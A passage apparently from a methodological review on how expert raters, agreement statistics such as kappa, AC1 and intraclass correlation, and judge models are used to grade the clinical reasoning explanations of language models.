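| Method | What the rater does | Probable result for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Decides whether the explanation is correct | Q fails |
| Five-point scale | Chooses a grade for correctness | A low or middling grade, depending on how serious the rater thinks the error is |
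| Count | Marks each conclusion true or false | One of two conclusions is false |
| Edit distance | Corrects the text until it is acceptable | The rater changes one word of 18 |
| Comparison | Chooses between P and Q | P wins, by an unknown margin |

Edit distance is far too lenient here, for the same reason as ROUGE-L. A yes-or-no question is too strict, because a trivial slip and a dangerous one get the same answer. Longer scales allow finer distinctions, but Croxford and colleagues warn that they also produce more disagreement between raters.

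### The QUEST review and framework

Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 studies in which people graded the output of language models in healthcare. The most common use, in 28% of the studies, was clinical decision support, where a model helps with diagnosis or treatment. Studies of this use had a median of two raters and 22 graded texts. Studies of medical education, patient education and patients' questions had medians of three or four raters and about 50 texts. So studies of the riskiest use had the fewest raters and texts, probably because qualified raters are scarce and expensive.

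Only 41 of the 142 studies reported that their raters were blind to the source of the text. Another 20 did not blind their raters, and most of the rest didn't mention blinding. Few studies published their instructions to raters, so readers often can't tell what a rater meant by a grade of 4.

The review sorts the qualities that raters scored into 17 kinds, in five groups whose initials spell QUEST:

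- **Quality of information:** accuracy, relevance, currency, comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement with established facts, and usefulness.
- **Understanding and reasoning:** whether the model interpreted the question correctly, and whether its answer follows logically.
- **Expression style and persona:** clarity and empathy.
- **Safety and harm:** bias, harm, recognition of the model's own limits, and fabrication.
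- **Trust and confidence:** trust and satisfaction.

Only one of the 17 concerns reasoning, and its example question is undemanding, since any evidence of correct reasoning steps in the answer is enough. Q would pass because its first half is sound. None of the 17 concerns faithfulness.

Based on the review, Tam and colleagues propose a procedure called the QUEST framework. In the planning phase, a hospital or research team defines what the model is for and who will use it, then chooses the qualities to score, writes guidelines and trains the raters. Next, the raters grade a first batch, compare results and discuss their disagreements. The team revises the guidelines and repeats these steps until agreement is high enough, for example a kappa of 0.7 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance). Finally, the team averages the grades for each quality and compares them with automatic measures.

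For decision support, the framework recommends at least 130 texts and six raters, although one of its two worked examples gives the minimum as seven. For education, it recommends 100 texts and four raters. These would be large improvements on a median of 22 texts and two raters. But the numbers of texts come from the 75th percentile of earlier studies, not from a calculation of how many texts it takes to detect a difference between two models.

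Repeating the grading until raters agree can also remove valid criticisms. If one rater marks P down for leaving out the risk of bleeding, a discussion aimed at consensus may persuade her to drop a fair criticism.

### Choosing between two answers

A rater who can't decide whether an explanation deserves a 3 or a 4 may still find it easy to say which of two explanations is better. For similar reasons, Xu and colleagues moved towards having raters compare texts. They began with an overall score for each text, then tried sorting the texts into good, medium and poor, and finally had physicians rank all the texts on a case from best to worst.

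When raters must choose the better of two texts, one wins even if both are bad. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman et al., 2025) deals with this by letting raters prefer either text, call the two equal ("neutral") or reject both ("none"). Raters choose separately for factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness, without knowing which model wrote which text. Doctors wrote 500 new test cases for the study so that no model could have seen them in training.

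Staff of John Snow Labs wrote the paper, which compares two of the company's medical language models with GPT-4o. For summaries of clinical text, the three doctors preferred the company's smaller model on factuality in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%, and rated them equal in 22%. The abstract describes gaps like this by saying that doctors preferred the company's model "45% to 92% more often", which sounds larger than a lead of 10 to 23 percentage points. On general medical questions with no source text, the smaller model led by five points on factuality and did not beat GPT-4o on clinical relevance.

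There are several reasons to be careful with these results. The paper describes the doctors as external hires in one place and as employees in another, and according to the paper they had worked with the company before. The authors declare no conflicts of interest. One doctor was a neurologist with a year of clinical practice, and all three graded every topic regardless of specialty. Brevity was one of the three criteria, and the company had trained its models to be brief. The doctors agreed very little on factuality, which matters most, and they changed about 17% of their choices on average when they repeated the task two weeks later. The four choices are a sensible improvement on a forced choice, and results from an independent team using them would be more convincing.

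### Scoring the reasoning apart from the diagnosis

Ajmal M. and colleagues designed *CLExEval* to test how a model's explanations change as evidence is removed. They chose 40 published cases of rare or unusual illness and made five versions of each. The first was the full case. The second omitted only the name of the diagnosis, the third also omitted the strongest clue, and the fourth omitted the two strongest. In the fifth, most of the important clues were missing or vague. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, each wrote out their reasoning and a final diagnosis for all 200 versions.

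Two raters scored each output on seven criteria: diagnosis, consideration of alternatives, use of evidence, depth of justification, completeness without overload, medical soundness, and communication. Each score was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With 200 versions and two models, this produced 5,600 scores.

GPT-4o-mini diagnosed 95% of the full cases correctly, but only 32.5% of the vaguest versions. Its explanations remained almost as fluent, and on the vaguest versions it still averaged 0.88 for communication, compared with 0.45 for diagnosis. Its score for depth of justification never fell below 0.5, even when the diagnosis was wrong. HuatuoGPT was worse overall, with 77.5% correct on the full cases and 22.5% on the vaguest, but its explanations deteriorated more visibly when it failed, which might make its errors easier to notice.

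In one case, a newborn had a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. Both models placed it further along, in the first part of the small bowel, and supported this with an orderly discussion of the X-rays and the alternatives. The raters gave HuatuoGPT's diagnosis a zero. Scoring the diagnosis separately was useful because a single overall grade might have obscured the error in a well-presented answer.

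The study also reports that models often reach the right diagnosis in their reasoning but give a different one as their answer. A program searched the reasoning behind each wrong answer and found the correct diagnosis in 59 of GPT-4o-mini's 86 failures and 44 of HuatuoGPT's 100. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both models were prompted to list three to five possible diagnoses, and the right one could be included without the model ever having favoured it.

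Another limitation is that the team tried a newer model, GPT-5.1-chat, but left it out because it would not write out its step-by-step reasoning. Any rating method that needs the full reasoning will have the same problem with models that give only a short summary of it.

Yano and colleagues divided the reasoning by stage of care. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, worked through nine kidney cases in nine steps, from summarising the patient to planning for sudden deterioration. Four specialists scored each step 0 for incorrect, 1 for reasonable but suboptimal, or 2 for correct, for a combined maximum of 8. Scoring the steps separately located weaknesses that a single grade for reasoning would have missed. The models did best at summarising the patient and at updating the diagnosis after test results, averaging 7.5 on both. They did worst at listing possible diagnoses at the outset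 and at proposing treatment, averaging about 6.6 on each. When a patient on treatment for a kidney disease suddenly developed a rare infection, the models failed to change the treatment plan adequately.

### Physicians' judgments and benchmark scores

Xu and colleagues tested whether physicians' opinions of models match the models' scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. They had six models and three doctors work through each of nine invented cases. The doctors were a senior specialist, a junior specialist and a doctor from another field. Each model and doctor questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, and recorded a diagnosis with reasons and a treatment plan.

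Then 37 other physicians, who could see the correct diagnosis, graded the results. Each physician took at least one group of three cases, scored every text from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, and ranked the nine texts on each case. The criteria came from interviews with 11 physicians and cover the logic of the questions to the patient, the accuracy and completeness of the diagnosis, the soundness of the reasoning, the treatment, and whether the text as a whole would be acceptable in practice.

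Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 ranked highest, with the senior specialists just behind them. Nearly all the models ranked above the doctors from other fields. Only one senior specialist worked on each case, so the models were compared with a handful of specialists rather than with specialists in general. The simulated patient answered every question clearly, which real patients do not.

Acceptability in practice was most strongly linked to a text's rank, perhaps partly because it is already close to an overall verdict. The logic of the questions mattered about as much as the accuracy of the diagnosis, although physicians had said in the interviews that a correct diagnosis mattered most.

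The benchmark was DiagnosisArena, which measures how often a model's first diagnosis of a real case is correct. Models that scored higher on it generally got better grades from the physicians, though the gain seemed to shrink at higher scores. Xu and colleagues fitted a curve that accounts for 97% of the variation, but a flexible curve will fit six data points closely whatever the true relationship is.

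The team tested what the benchmark leaves out by scrambling the physicians' scores on one criterion at a time and checking whether the ranking of the models moved closer to the benchmark's. The ranking moved closer in 8,065 of 10,000 trials when they scrambled acceptability, 7,143 when they scrambled the logic of the questions, and 147 when they scrambled the accuracy of the diagnosis. With six models this is only suggestive, but it makes sense that a test of final diagnoses would miss how a model reached them.

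The physicians added comments that identified specific flaws in the models' reasoning. One model recommended a large volume of fluid for a patient whose kidneys had failed after heart failure. A physician objected that this was textbook advice for the kidneys but ignored that the patient's heart was too weak to handle the fluid. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological disease that most other models had missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and didn't support the diagnosis.

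### Is expert rating a gold standard?

The argument for treating expert grades as the standard can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Judging a clinical explanation takes medical knowledge, so people with that knowledge can tell a good one from a bad one.
2. Their grades reflect the medical quality of the explanation and not its length, its style or what the rater already knows.
3. Competent raters give similar grades, or grades whose average is meaningful.
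4. Researchers can collect enough grades, on comparable scales.
5. Therefore, researchers should check other measures of explanations against expert grades.

The claim about medical knowledge is well supported for errors that are visible in the text, such as the fluid for the patient with heart failure. Ajmal M. and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini 142 outputs that their raters had failed, along with the correct diagnoses, and it passed 68 of them. This counts against GPT-4o-mini only if the raters were right, but many of the errors were simply wrong diagnoses. It is less clear how much a rater's specialty matters. In the study by Xu and colleagues, specialists graded cases in their own field slightly more harshly than other physicians did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

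Grades may also reflect more than medical quality. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians chose between models' answers to medical questions, and the answers they preferred were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others. Longer answers may contain more useful information, and length no longer predicted which answer won once the analysis accounted for other features. Bold text and lists still did, but adjusting for style barely changed the ranking of the models, apart from some movement at the top.

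This is a good reply to the worry that verbose models win unfairly, but it doesn't show that the winners are safe. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers in paired comparisons were again longer, and the answers that people would choose tended to score worse on safety-critical criteria. Errors were much more common in longer, more complex cases, yet the models seldom declined to answer these cases or referred the patient on. A ranking can therefore be robust to style and still favor less safe answers. Grading safety and correctness separately protects against this better than asking for a single preference.

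Knowing the right answer may also bias a rater's judgment. Raters who know that a diagnosis is wrong will look for faults in the reasoning that they might forgive if it were right. In a pilot by Xu and colleagues, the scores for correct diagnosis and sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.76. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M. and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the diagnosis and the depth of justification, which they take as evidence that good explanations and good diagnoses go together. They may be right, but raters who let the diagnosis influence their other scores would produce the same figures. Raters could grade the reasoning before seeing the reference diagnosis, although a specialist will often know the answer anyway.

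Raters also disagree for good reasons. The four kidney specialists in the study by Yano and colleagues agreed so little that even their combined scores had low reliability (0.36, where 1 would be perfect). Clinicians can differ even about what to grade. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), four clinicians could edit the list of scoring criteria they were given for each case, and one of them changed it in 44 of 52 cases, adding 30 criteria in all. In the invented case, a surgeon might insist that a good explanation mention the risk of bleeding, while a lung specialist might want to hear more about the X-ray. An average of their grades describes neither opinion, though it is still useful for comparing models if the same people grade all of them. A low average could mean either a poor explanation or a divided panel, so studies should also publish the individual grades.

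Expert rating is slow, which limits its scale. Creating the *CLExEval* dataset and its grades took about 1,000 hours for two models and 40 cases. The 5,600 scores came from 800 readings, so if grading took most of that time, each reading took around an hour. Repeating the work for every new model is impractical, and the models in a study are usually out of date by the time it appears. As a compromise, researchers commonly have experts grade a small sample and use those grades to check a less time-consuming measure.

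Researchers also can't make up for small studies by pooling them, because the scales don't match. In the study by Yano and colleagues, the middle grade means "reasonable but suboptimal", while in the study by Xu and colleagues, the middle grade for diagnosis means an inaccurate diagnosis in the correct direction. Converting both to 50% would give a passable answer and a wrong one the same score. Comparing models within a single study avoids this problem, and most of the reliable findings from expert rating come from such comparisons.

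Better raters and scales would not help measure faithfulness. A careful rater will reject Q and accept both P and the consultant's version, despite the latter's lower ROUGE-L score. But she must give Model One and Model Two the same grade, because both submit P. Even if she notices "suspected embolism" in the referral letter, she can't tell which model relied on it.

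## How far raters agree, and what that shows

If one doctor gives an explanation a 4 and another gives it a 2, the grade depends partly on who graded it. Researchers therefore often have two or more people grade the same explanations and report how closely the grades match. This check is popular because it requires only another rater, not a known right answer. But there are several ways to calculate agreement, and they can produce 0.23 or 0.89 for the same set of grades.

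### Two doctors and 100 explanations

Percentage agreement is the share of explanations that both raters put in the same category. Suppose two doctors read 100 explanations and accept or reject each one. The table shows two invented results. In both, the doctors agree on 90 of the 100 explanations.

| | Lopsided set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 88 | 45 |
| Both reject | 2 | 45 |
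| Only Doctor A accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only Doctor B accepts | 5 | 5 |

In the lopsided set, each doctor accepts 93 of the 100 explanations. Two people who each accepted 93% at random would agree on about 87 of the 100. In the balanced set, each doctor accepts 50, and two people who each accepted half at random would agree on only 50.

Cohen's kappa expresses the raters' agreement as a share of what was possible beyond luck:

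κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own acceptance rate but chose at random. For the lopsided set, κ = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. For the balanced set, κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Many studies describe kappa in words using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.23 is "fair" and 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. The 0.23 is also imprecise, because it depends on the 12 explanations that at least one doctor rejected. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for the balanced set.

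### Is the low value a defect or a warning?

Two doctors can agree on nine explanations out of ten and still have a low kappa if they rate most of the explanations as good. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and have argued about it since at least 1990. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the case against kappa. If most of the explanations really are good, two competent doctors will both accept most of them because they know medicine, but the kappa formula attributes much of that agreement to chance. The formula also assumes that raters guess on every item, which is not how doctors work.

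The best-known alternative is Gwet's AC1. Gwet assumed that raters guess on only some of the items, and took a lopsided set of ratings as a sign that they seldom guessed. The formula is kappa's with pₑ replaced by 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of explanations that the raters accepted. This term is 0.13 for the lopsided set, so AC1 is 0.89. For the balanced set AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa, so by this measure the doctors agreed better on the lopsided set.

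Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that AC1 might always be the appropriate choice. Three raters in their study classified 57 clinical trials, partly by whether researchers had randomised individual patients or whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues considered the AC1 plausible and the kappa misleading.

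Their own counts suggest otherwise. One rater classed all 57 trials as individual. The other two found four and six community trials, and the totals imply that they agreed on only one of them. The hard part of the task was recognising a community trial, and the raters hardly agreed on which trials those were. The kappa of 0.04 describes this fairly, although its confidence interval was so wide that the true value is very uncertain. Kappa was also low when the raters classified the trials' designs, and Zec and colleagues say that the raters lacked the expertise to recognise the less common types.

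Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two independent raters with the same acceptance rate π will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given level of agreement it rises as the ratings become more lopsided. In their example, two raters each accept 90% of the items and never reject the same one. They agree on 80% of the items, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76. Vach and Gerke regard the pressure on researchers to switch to AC1 as an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

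For clinical explanations, it is safer to treat a low kappa as a warning. The main reason to grade them is to catch the bad ones, and in the lopsided set, both doctors rejected only two of the 12 explanations that at least one of them rejected. If a hospital had one doctor check each explanation, whether a bad one got through would depend heavily on which doctor was on duty. But the critics are right that a kappa of 0.23 poorly describes how the doctors handled the good explanations.

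*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings instead of choosing one overall statistic. In the lopsided set, agreement is 2 × 88 / (2 × 88 + 10), or 95%, for acceptances and 2 × 2 / (2 × 2 + 10), or 29%, for rejections. Both figures are 90% in the balanced set. Anyone can calculate all of these statistics from the four counts, so publishing the counts would be more useful than settling on one statistic.

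### Grades on a scale, and panels of raters

Most studies of explanations use more than two grades, and many use more than two raters. Fleiss' kappa works with any number of raters. Its observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that chose the same grade, and its chance agreement is calculated from how often the whole panel used each grade.

Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa don't account for how far apart two grades are, so a 3 and a 2 count as the same disagreement as a 3 and a 0. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. With the common quadratic weights, a gap of three grades counts nine times as much as a gap of one. McKinney and colleagues recommend weighted kappa for ordered categories.

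Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with ordered or unordered grades, and with missing ratings. For the two doctors it is 0.24 on the lopsided set and 0.80 on the balanced one, so using alpha instead of kappa does not avoid the paradox.

Researchers who treat grades as numbers usually report an intraclass correlation. Grades vary because the explanations differ in quality, because some raters are stricter than others, and because raters are inconsistent. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation that comes from the explanations. *Intraclass correlations* (1979) distinguishes six forms, which depend partly on whether a study will use one rater's grades or an average. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, a 2026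 study of answers to dental patients, uses this pair:

One rater: ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (R − 1)MSE + R(MSR − MSE)/n]

Average of R raters: ICC(2,R) = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (MSR − MSE)/n]

There are n explanations and R raters. The three MS terms are mean squares, a standard measure of variation. MSB measures variation between explanations, MSR measures variation between raters, and MSE measures the remaining variation.

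The two doctors who grade three explanations 1, 2, 3 and 3, 4, 5 have a Pearson correlation of 1, but their intraclass correlation (ICC) is lower if it counts differences in strictness. The mean squares are 2 between explanations (MSB), 6 between raters (MSR) and 0 for error (MSE), so the ICC is 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.33, for one rater and 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.50, for the average of both. Other forms of the ICC ignore differences in strictness and would give 1, so a reported ICC is hard to interpret unless the study names the form.

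The average of several raters' scores can be much more reliable than one rater's score. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a blinded study from October 2026, three raters graded models' answers to questions about recovery from back surgery. The intraclass correlation for completeness was 0.32 for one rater and 0.59 for the average of three. The figures were 0.25 and 0.49 for patient safety, and 0.15 and 0.35 for relevance. Because even the averages were unreliable, the study treats its comparisons of models on clarity, relevance and patient safety as provisional. This was the right decision, though it leaves the study without a firm result on safety.

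The Spearman–Brown formula converts between the two kinds of figure. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The back surgery study would have needed nine raters to reach a reliability of 0.8 for completeness. In the other direction, the four kidney specialists' combined reliability of 0.36 implies about 0.12 for any one of them.

Like kappa, the intraclass correlation depends on the explanations being rated as well as on the raters. Suppose the raters' inconsistency contributes a variance of 0.25 and the differences between explanations contribute 0.75. The intraclass correlation is then 0.75. If the same raters, just as consistent as before, grade newer models whose explanations are more alike, so that the differences contribute only 0.25, it falls to 0.50. Measured agreement may therefore fall as models improve, if their explanations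 also become more alike.

### What 96.6% agreement meant

The 2023 study by Yang and colleagues shows how much the choice of statistic matters. Three PhD students graded explanations of mental-health classifications from 0 to 3. The study reported high agreement among them, with a figure of 96.6% for ChatGPT's explanations, but it counted a grade as agreed if at least two of the three students had given it.

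This criterion is very easy to meet by chance, because only two of the three raters have to give the same grade. Three people choosing at random among four grades can produce 64 combinations, and all three grades differ in only 24 of them, so random raters would agree 62.5% of the time. If each still chose at random but gave the top grade 70% of the time and the other three equally often, they would agree 87% of the time. ChatGPT's grades were bunched near the top, so 96.6% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds.

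The study also reports Fleiss' kappa. In the table, "reliability" is one of the qualities the annotators graded. It means how far the explanation could be trusted to support the classification.

| Explanations | Majority agreement | Fluency | Reliability | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, all 163 | 96.6% | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| ChatGPT, 42 wrong classifications | 98.8% | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
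| InstructGPT-3, 121 | 89.9% | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether the text read well, but much less on whether it was complete or good overall. The kappa for overall quality is lowest for ChatGPT's wrong classifications, where the majority figure is highest. That kappa is highest for InstructGPT-3, probably because it is easy to agree that a missing explanation deserves a 0, but the majority figure is lowest there.

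The kappa paradox may explain part of the low values, since most of ChatGPT's grades were high. It can't be the whole reason, because the fluency grades were the most lopsided and had the highest kappa. A better defence of the study is that Fleiss' kappa ignores how close two grades are. If most of the disagreements were between a 2 and a 3, a weighted kappa would be higher than 0.36. Yang and colleagues say that ten of their 16 kappas were at least moderate (0.41 or more), but the published figures show nine, three of which are for ChatGPT's fluency.

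Low agreement also limits how closely an automatic score can correlate with the human grades. In theory, the correlation can't exceed the square root of the grades' reliability. If 0.36 is a rough estimate of one annotator's reliability, the average of three annotators has a reliability of about 0.63, and the maximum correlation is about 0.79. BARTScore's best correlation for overall quality is far lower, at 0.428, so noisy grades explain some of its weakness but not most of it.

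Raw percentages can overstate agreement just as much when language models do the grading. An audit cited by Jiang and colleagues found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

### How medical educators raised agreement

Medical educators had the same problem with notes written by students and trainee doctors. One of their tools, IDEA, scores four parts of the reasoning in a note: the interpretive summary of the patient's problem, the differential diagnosis (the list of possible causes), the explanation of the likeliest cause, and the alternatives. According to Jiang and colleagues, raters using IDEA had intraclass correlations of 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. This agreement is moderate, good enough for feedback but not for deciding whether a student passes. Raters graded each part on a three-point scale, but the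 form didn't describe what a note had to contain to earn each grade.

In 2021, Schaye, Miller and colleagues set out to supply those descriptions in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*. Four physicians in New York graded real admission notes, compared their scores, discussed why they differed and reworded the form. After three rounds and 90 notes they had Revised-IDEA, which scores a note out of 10, mostly by counting features instead of relying on the rater's impressions. A note gets a point for each of four features in its summary, such as key risk factors or the time course of the illness. The explanation of the main diagnosis scores 0 if it is missing, 1 if it contains one objective finding and 2 if it contains two or more. The explanation of the alternatives is scored the same way. The differential diagnosis scores 2 if the note names specific possibilities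 and ranks them.

Three of the physicians then graded the same 50 notes, and their intraclass correlation was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90). Other doctors could use the form after a 15-minute introduction.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The same team's intraclass correlation with the original IDEA was 0.55, but this was based on only 15 notes, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.84. The raters who reached 0.84 with the new form had also written it and spent three rounds settling their differences, so doctors elsewhere might agree less. Schaye and colleagues don't specify whether 0.84 applies to one rater or to the average of three. If it is the average, the figure for one rater is about 0.64, which is no better than the original tool's best result. The single-rater figure matters because only one physician graded each of the other 202 notes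 in the study.

Jiang and colleagues note that nobody has established how reliable Revised-IDEA is for text written by language models. A later project used Revised-IDEA as the human standard for training computers to grade notes. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* reports that the team merged the two explanation scores into one because the available AI models would have had difficulty distinguishing them. Merging categories often makes agreement easier, but the merged score no longer shows whether a note explained its main diagnosis or the alternatives.

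### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that another rater would give a similar grade, but not of validity, meaning that the grade reflects the quality it is supposed to reflect. Validity requires some reliability, because grades that are mostly noise can't reflect anything, but two raters can also agree because they make the same mistake.

Counting findings makes it more likely that raters will agree and still miss an error. The physicians who developed Revised-IDEA didn't have the patients' full charts, so they graded whether a note showed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. They expected a supervisor using the form to check both. Suppose two raters used it as the developers did and scored Text Q, which wrongly says that the clear X-ray argues for pneumonia. Both would count two findings for the clot and one for the alternative and give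 Text Q three points, the same score as Text P. They would agree perfectly and both miss the error.

Doctors can also share a false belief. If both doctors had wrongly learned that a clear X-ray rules out a pulmonary embolism, they would agree in rejecting P. Agreement gives no information about faithfulness, because any number of doctors would give Model One and Model Two the same grade.

One way to check the validity of ratings is to compare them with evidence from outside the rating exercise. For example, scores on the original IDEA correlated weakly (0.24) with students' final grades in internal medicine. Ratings of a model's explanation could be compared with the patient's eventual diagnosis, or with the results of an experiment on what drove the model's answer.

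Careful raters can also disagree. Jiang and colleagues note that decisions about managing a patient often have more than one defensible answer. For the woman with the embolism, one doctor might give a 5 to an explanation that recommends a full dose of blood thinner at once, and another, worried about bleeding, might give it a 2. A rule that such explanations always get a 5 would raise kappa without making the grades more accurate.

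### What to do when raters disagree

Many studies adjudicate disagreements, either by having the raters discuss the case or by letting a third person decide. This works when the question has an answer, such as whether a clear X-ray is evidence for pneumonia. Agreement statistics should use the grades raters gave before any discussion, because grades given afterwards are no longer independent. In *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability*, a 2020 study of 230 medical students, teams of raters compared scores on batches of notes until they agreed on the criteria, and then settled the final scores by agreement. Their intraclass correlations were between 0.77 and 0.98. Colleagues can reach this level of agreement after practising together, but a newcomer using the same form would probably do worse.

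Averaging raters' grades is suitable for comparing models, but it can hide a warning about a single explanation. Grades of 0, 3 and 3 average to 2, although the rater who gave the 0 may have noticed a dangerous error. Yang and colleagues averaged their annotators' grades. Researchers concerned about safety could look again at every explanation that any rater graded very low, whatever its average.

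Publishing every rater's grade keeps the spread of opinion visible. Script concordance tests, which medical schools use, build this spread into the scoring. The candidate sees a possible diagnosis and a new finding, and rates how much less or more likely the finding makes the diagnosis, from −2 to +2. The score depends on how the answer compares with those of an expert panel, so an answer that only some experts chose can earn partial credit. Jiang and colleagues describe a test of ten language models on 750 such questions. The models did substantially worse than on multiple-choice exams, and chose the extreme answers too often. A marking scheme with one right answer per question could not have shown how far the models' answers were from the range of expert opinion.

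None of these methods separates carelessness from a real difference of opinion. Telling them apart requires the same raters to repeat some judgments after a delay, as the doctors in the *CLEVER* study did. If two doctors disagree with each other no more often than each disagrees with their own earlier grades, clearer instructions or more raters should help. If they disagree with each other much more often, they probably hold different views about what a good explanation needs.

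## Language models as judges, with and without rubrics

Doctors' grades take a long time to collect and vary from one doctor to the next, so many researchers have a second language model grade the explanations. A judge model can grade 500 explanations in under an hour for less than a dollar. How closely its grades resemble an expert's depends heavily on what it receives along with the explanation.

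### What a judge model receives

A judge model is usually an ordinary language model with written instructions that specify the quality to grade, the scale, and whether to answer with a number or with yes or no. In reference-free judging, the model gets only the question and the explanation, so it has to rely on its own medical knowledge. In reference-guided judging, it also gets a reference to compare the explanation with. Some researchers supply a rubric and ask the model about each criterion separately.

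Small changes to the instructions can change the grade. Borisov and colleagues had six judge models grade summaries of patient records on scales of four, five, seven and ten points. For the completeness of one summary, Mistral-Small-3.1 gave 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, although it listed the same faults each time. Longer instructions did not reliably help. On most criteria, the judge models came closest to radiologists' grades when the prompt described only the top and bottom of the scale, or didn't describe the scale at all.

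Researchers check a judge model by having experts grade a sample of the same texts. They then report how strongly the two sets of grades correlate, how often they match, or whether they rank the evaluated models in the same order. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

### MedThink-Bench

In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested the same judge model with and without a reference. They selected 500 difficult questions from public medical datasets, and medical experts wrote out the reasoning for each one as a list of steps. Two physicians annotated each question, and a third settled disagreements. Twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3 and open medical models such as MedGemma-27B, then answered the questions and explained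 their reasoning.

In the reference-guided version, the judge model (GPT-4o-mini) saw the question, the whole explanation and one expert step at a time. It decided whether the explanation supported that step. The score for an explanation is:

R = (expert steps that the explanation supports) / (all expert steps)

For the breathless woman, the expert's steps might be that recent surgery points to a clot, that the swollen leg does too, and that the clear X-ray makes pneumonia less likely. Text P supports all three and scores 1. Text Q gets the X-ray wrong and scores 0.67. ROUGE-L had scored Q far above P, so this is a large improvement. The consultant's explanation scores only 0.33, though its reasoning is as good as the reference's, because it mentions the operation but not the swollen leg or pneumonia.

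In the reference-free version, the judge model estimated how many steps the question needed and then counted how many the explanation contained, so it scored the explanation against its own estimate. The table shows the lowest and highest average scores under each method.

| Scoring method | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.453 (Med42-70B) | 0.759 (MedGemma-27B) |
| Judge model with expert steps | 0.482 (Med42-70B) | 0.769 (MedGemma-27B) |
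| Judge model without expert steps | 0.823 (Med42-70B) | 0.907 (Qwen3-32B) |
| BERTScore | 0.554 (HuatuoGPT-o1-70B) | 0.630 (Med42-70B) |

Without the expert steps, the judge model gave a score of 0.823 to a model whose explanations contained less than half of the necessary reasoning, according to the experts. BERTScore ranked that model first and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B last, though the experts considered HuatuoGPT-o1-70B one of the strongest.

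The reference-guided judge's scores correlated with the experts' scores at between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on which model had written the explanations. Without the reference, the correlation was between 0.01 and 0.27, and for the similarity scores it was between −0.17 and 0.45. When the judge ranked the twelve models, Kendall's tau with the experts' ranking was 0.88 with the expert steps as a reference and 0.06 without them.

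The experts took about 62 hours to grade the explanations. GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes, or 1.4% of that time, and cost about 80 cents. These figures leave out the time the experts spent writing the steps, which Zhou and colleagues say limited the size of the dataset.

The correlation of 0.87 may also overstate the judge model's ability. Zhou and colleagues say in one description that the experts decided for themselves how many steps each question needed, and in another that they checked for the steps already on the list. If the experts used the list, they and the judge model were working from the same checklist. The correlation would then show that a model can apply an expert's checklist, which is useful, but not that it can decide what belongs on one.

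The score also rewards coverage without penalising extra false statements, so an explanation could cover every expert step, add a dangerous error and still score 1. MedGemma-27B had the best explanations by this measure but answered only 38% of the questions correctly, while o3 answered 69% correctly. Zhou and colleagues rightly point out that partly valid reasoning can precede a wrong answer and that bad reasoning can precede a right one.

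The judge model made a fair number of mistakes on individual steps. Experts had rejected about 15% of the steps it credited, and it failed to credit about 16% of the steps they had accepted. In one case it credited a line of reasoning that was later abandoned in the explanation.

The choice of judge model affected the scores more than the wording of the prompt did. Five versions of the prompt produced average scores between 0.54 and 0.57 for the same explanations by Llama-3.3-70B. Large judge models scored those explanations between 0.52 and 0.55, but three small Llama models scored them between 0.70 and 0.89. A hospital that switched to a small judge model to save money could see its scores rise even if the explanations had not improved.

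### Missing information

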